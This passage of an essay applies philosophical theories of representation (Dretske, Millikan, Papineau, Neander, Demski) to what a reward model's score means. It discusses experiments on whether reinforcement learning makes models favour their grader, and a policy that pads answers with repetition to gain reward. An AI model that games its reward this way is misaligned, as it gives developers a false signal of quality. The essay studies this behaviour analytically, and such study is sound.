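The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. The models and training runs differ, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks isn't enough by itself to make a model favour its grader.

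A model that reliably follows the grader may still be aiming at something else. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of motivations that training could favour, and argues that reward-seeking is not special among them. One such model would choose actions that lead to high reward over a whole training episode, while another would care only about the return the algorithm credits to each individual action. The two could behave identically throughout training, so telling them apart would require giving them beliefs under which these aims conflict, as the invented documents did for graders and users.

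## What fixes the meaning of a reward signal: training, correlation or use

Giving a model new beliefs about its grader can help show what the model aims at, but it doesn't settle what the reward signal means, for example whether a high score for a padded answer is a mistake or an accurate measure of the answer's length. Philosophers have debated the same kind of question about animals since the 1980s, with the frog as their standard example.

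A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past. In its habitat such things are usually flies, so the frog gets fed, but it also snaps at flying specks of dirt. Some state in the frog's brain triggers the snap. If that state means "fly" or "food", the frog is wrong about the speck, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right even though it gets no food.

### Competing accounts of the frog

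Many philosophers regard the possibility of error as essential to representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the simplest theory, on which a signal means whatever causes it, fails because it makes error impossible. If crumpled paper blowing down a street makes someone think of a cat, paper is one of the thought's causes. On this theory, the thought would therefore mean "cat or crumpled paper", and it would be true.

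Fred Dretske explains representation in terms of information. One state indicates another if, under the right background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would no longer do so if squirrels started ringing doorbells. On his account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets this function from natural selection or learning. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to perform its function.

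Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske saw that this is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic direction. Both descriptions fit the bacteria's history, so it can't settle which is right. Dretske's first solution was to require that a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be what its state indicates.

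Jerry Fodor raised a similar objection. If flies and small dark moving things always occur together in the frog's habitat, detecting one is exactly as useful as detecting the other. The usual reply is that functions depend on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because the prey's size, colour and movement caused frogs to detect it, and its nutrients kept them alive.

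Karen Neander argues that a signal's meaning depends on the system that produces it. Natural selection can favour only responses that the system can make. The frog's visual system responds to size, colour and movement but can't respond to nutrients, so its signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing". A frog can still make mistakes, such as when brain damage makes it snap at an experimenter's hand.

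Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal, the consumer, and asks what had to be true on past occasions when using the signal helped. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so on her account the signal means "frog food". Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a general formula for theories of this kind, in which a consumer responds to a signal $R$ with behaviour $B$ to achieve an end $E$, and $R$ represents the condition $C$ that ensures $B$ achieves $E$. The specific job of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, and other systems swallow and digest them, so Papineau concludes that the signal means "flying insect in that direction".

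In this view, a signal can be wrong most of the time. Suppose vervet monkeys gave their eagle alarm mostly for clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps only when there is an eagle.

Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an example about imaginary creatures called kimu, which predators called snorf hunt at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb hills to watch the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that their new brain state means "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would approach a red flag even if snorf surrounded it. Papineau replies that the snorf reading is natural if the state does nothing except keep kimu away from snorf. If kimu also used it for other purposes, such as finding apples, it might well mean "red".

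### The same accounts applied to a padded answer

These theories concern animals and people, so applying them to a reward model's score is an extrapolation. Some philosophers have applied similar ideas to language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the training loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that human feedback differs importantly from next-word prediction, in that it tends to eliminate unsuitable answers because they are unsuitable. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is sceptical about fine-tuning, arguing that it isn't why language models are so impressive. That doubt has less force for a reward model, because its score doesn't exist until someone trains the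 model on preferences.

The made-up reward model from earlier rewards both helpfulness and length. In its training data the two always increased together, just as small dark moving things in Fodor's example were always flies. A policy then gains 1.5 points by adding repetition.

| What fixes the meaning | What a high score means | Is the padded answer's extra 1.5 points an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes the signal | Helpful or long | No |
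| What the signal has the function of indicating (Dretske) | "Helpful" and "long" both fit | Undecided |
| What selection made the producer respond to (Neander) | A mixture of helpfulness and length | No |
| What makes the consumer's behaviour succeed (Millikan, Papineau) | Depends on the consumer | Depends on the consumer |

Dretske's requirement of continued learning resembles Gao and colleagues' idea of training a new reward model on fresh comparisons in each round. If helpful answers are long in one round and short in the next, length can't be what the score indicates throughout. But developers eventually stop collecting comparisons, and the set of cues is then fixed. Barry Loewer made the same point about Dretske's account, since a creature's learning ends when it dies.

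On Neander's account, it is hard to explain how the score could represent its official target, "annotators would prefer this answer". When the reward model scores a new answer, the annotators haven't chosen yet and probably never will, so their choice can't have caused the score. Thoughts about the future raise the same problem, because future events can't cause present thoughts. Neander's account covers only perception, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that a score is unlike a perception.

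Papineau's idea of specific jobs suggests that different parts of a reward model can have different meanings. In his account of vision, an edge detector represents edges because later stages use its output to build representations of whole objects. Similarly, an internal feature could mean "long" because later layers use it as a measure of length, while the score they compute means "preferred". When a policy pads its answers, the score would be wrong even though the feature correctly represents the answers as long.

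### Demski's version: what something optimised the score to reflect

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, defines a symbol's meaning as whatever the symbol has been optimised to reflect accurately. By this definition, a map is about the land because the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the land. Correlation can't explain why the land isn't also about the map, because correlation is symmetric.

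Training a reward model adjusts its score to fit annotators' choices, so by this definition the score is about those choices. If annotators wouldn't choose the padded answer, its high score is an error. Reinforcement learning adjusts the answers to raise the score but leaves the reward model unchanged, so the score is still about annotators' choices. Demski treats lying similarly. Someone who falsely claims to be very wealthy picks words for their effect on the listener, not for their accuracy. The words keep their usual meaning because other speakers continue to use them and correct their use.

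Demski accepts that several processes can optimise the same symbol for different purposes, as when scientists and the general public use the word "theory". At least two processes optimise a reward model's score. The training algorithm fits the score to the annotators' choices in the data, while developers select annotators, write instructions and discard poor reward models so that the score will reflect quality. If annotators like padding, a padded answer's score accurately reflects their choices but misrepresents the answer's quality.

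### Who uses the score?

Theories based on use have to identify the signal's consumer. One candidate is the reinforcement learning algorithm, which responds to an above-average score by making the answer more likely. If the algorithm's end is only a higher average score, Papineau's condition $C$ is that the answer scores above average. Every above-average score meets that condition, so none could be wrong, and the theory fails to explain the difference between correct and incorrect scores.

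Another option is to define the score's meaning by what made the algorithm succeed. If length supplied most of the rise in the score, a high score might simply mean "long". This definition allows for errors but identifies the wrong ones, because a high score would be a mistake for a brief, excellent answer but not for 900 words of repetition.

A defender of this approach can reply that the algorithm and the developer are two consumers with different ends. The developer uses the score to decide which answers to reinforce and which policy to release, and these decisions succeed only if higher-scoring answers are better. The padded answer's score is therefore an error for the developer, even if it isn't one for the algorithm. Papineau allows one thing to have two functions. For example, an inflated belief about one's social status might both guide decisions and boost confidence, and its falsity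 would interfere only with the decisions.

This reply preserves the developer's meaning, but the algorithm probably doesn't need a separate one. Developers keep using reinforcement learning because it has produced better chatbots. If we judge the algorithm's function by that history, as Millikan would, its function is to improve answers, and the padded answer's score is an error for the algorithm too. If we deny that it has any such function, we are left with only the causal fact that high scores make answers more common. That fact and the reward model's bias towards length are enough to explain the padding, so we don't also have to say that the score means "long".

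A score's meaning could still change through use. Some theorists hold that a trait's function depends on what it was recently selected for, so penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight. Suppose a company finds that its helpfulness reward model favours long answers and keeps it because long answers hold users' attention. On such a theory, the score could come to mean "will hold attention" without any change in the network.

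### Is reward the goal, or evidence about it?

A related dispute about agents that learn from reward concerns Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions goals must meet for this hypothesis to hold.

Paul de Font-Reaulx, posting online as paul dfr, distinguishes two readings of reward. On the constitutive reading, which he takes to be the textbook one, the agent optimises for the signal itself. On the evidential reading, the signal is evidence about something else that the agent is trying to obtain.

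de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends the evidential reading for people. If reward were just the brain's innate response to things like food and sex, then love and science would be only means to that response. The ideal life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it. If reward were instead the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem, it would be hard to explain how they acquired them, because learning already needs something to aim at. His solution is that reward signals are evidence of what he calls basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence of distance. Pressing the button then resembles an optical illusion. Basic value is whatever quantity the mind tries to estimate, and nothing in the world has to match it. Someone could optimise for holiness even if nothing is holy.

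Researchers disagree about whether a reward signal can be wrong. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, hold that reward functions depend on the organism and that none is more "veridical" than another. De Font-Reaulx holds that a signal can be wrong about the agent's own basic value. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also considers it incomplete to equate an agent's values with its representations of reward.

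Developers usually treat a reward model's score as evidence of quality, but standard training algorithms maximise it as if it were the goal. The difference matters in the earlier made-up example, where one answer in 10,000 contains a certain mistake and scores five points above average. The other answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so only about one in a billion would score even 1.2 points above average. An agent that knew these figures and treated the score as evidence would conclude that an answer five points above average almost certainly contained the mistake, whereas an agent that treated the score as the goal would give that answer as often as the KL penalty allowed.

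Treating the score as evidence helps only if the agent also has some idea of how the score goes wrong. De Font-Reaulx notes that, under simplifying assumptions, an ordinary learning algorithm still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average in each situation. It fails if the signal is consistently misleading, as when the goal is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. A bonus for length is misleading in this way. Averaging 100 scores reduces a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to about 0.1 but leaves a 1.5-point bonus for padding unchanged.

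Neither reading describes what a particular trained policy aims at, which Højmark and colleagues' experiments address.

### Prediction errors and the estimates they correct

Nicholas Shea's work on reward prediction errors concerns a different signal. In temporal-difference learning, which neuroscientists use to model dopamine activity, the error is

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the future rewards expected before and after the latest step. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. The first time, the mouse expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the sound's value rises. Once the mouse fully expects the cheese, the error is 0, even though the cheese is still worth 1.

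Shea holds that the error signal is about another representation. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains that, on this view, the signal indicates that the estimate of expected reward is inaccurate. Other philosophers doubt that the signal represents anything and regard it as an adjustment with its own standards of success.

If Shea is right, a signal can be accurate about expected reward while the reward itself is wrong. PPO, for example, usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score. Suppose the critic predicts 1 and a padded answer scores 2.5. The error of 1.5 correctly shows that the prediction was too low, but the padding has not made the answer more helpful. When prediction errors shrink during training, the critic is predicting the score better, but the score may still reward padding.

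### Validity belongs to an interpretation and a use

Psychologists met a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when no single observation defines a quality, such as anxiety, researchers need a theory of how it relates to other things, so that they can check whether test scores behave as the theory predicts. If the theory predicts that anxiety rises before an operation but the scores don't rise, something is wrong with the test or the theory. Such evidence supports a particular inference from the scores, so the same test can be valid for one inference and not for another.

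Samuel Messick extended this to the actions people take based on scores, describing validity in 1989 as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support both those actions and the conclusions people draw. Scores can fail by leaving out part of the quality they are meant to measure, or by varying for irrelevant reasons, as when a mathematics test written in difficult prose also measures reading.

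Reward models can miss relevant features and respond to irrelevant ones. The mathematics models that Xu and colleagues studied often missed mistakes in solutions, and many reward models give credit for length. But whether length is irrelevant depends on how the score is interpreted. Length is a legitimate part of a score that is supposed to predict the choices of annotators who like long answers, but it is a source of error if developers interpret the same score as a measure of accuracy.

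How a score is used matters even when its interpretation stays the same. Razin and colleagues' compressed score, for example, was ideal for best-of-$n$, but a policy trained on it with reinforcement learning improved slowly.

Using a score can also undermine a previously valid interpretation of it. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that selecting on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal, as when teachers teach to the test. They add that the failure is often only partial. If meaning were just correlation, a score's meaning would change whenever the score became a worse proxy, as linear reliance does. If training fixes the meaning, we can instead say that the meaning stayed the same and the score became less accurate.

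### What experiments can settle

Experiments can show, without a theory of meaning, whether extra words alone raise a score, whether a policy started adding them, and whether its answers became more useful. Experiments can also help show which cues training made the network rely on. For example, developers could retrain the made-up reward model on data in which length is no longer correlated with helpfulness, and check whether the bonus for length disappears. But the result wouldn't show whether relying on length makes the score *about* length.

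In the Swampman thought experiment, a freak accident creates an exact physical copy of a person. Suppose an accident instead produced a network with the same weights as a trained reward model. It would score every answer just as the trained model does and be equally useful for best-of-$n$. Theories that base meaning on past selection or training imply that its scores have no meaning, at least until someone uses them. No test of the network could show whether those theories are right.

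For a developer deciding what to repair, the most useful test is whether the annotators would choose the padded answer if they saw it. If they wouldn't, the reward model is mispredicting their choices, and new comparisons that include padded answers should help. If they would, the reward model is predicting their choices correctly, and more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce its preference for padding. The developer would then have to change the instructions or the annotators.
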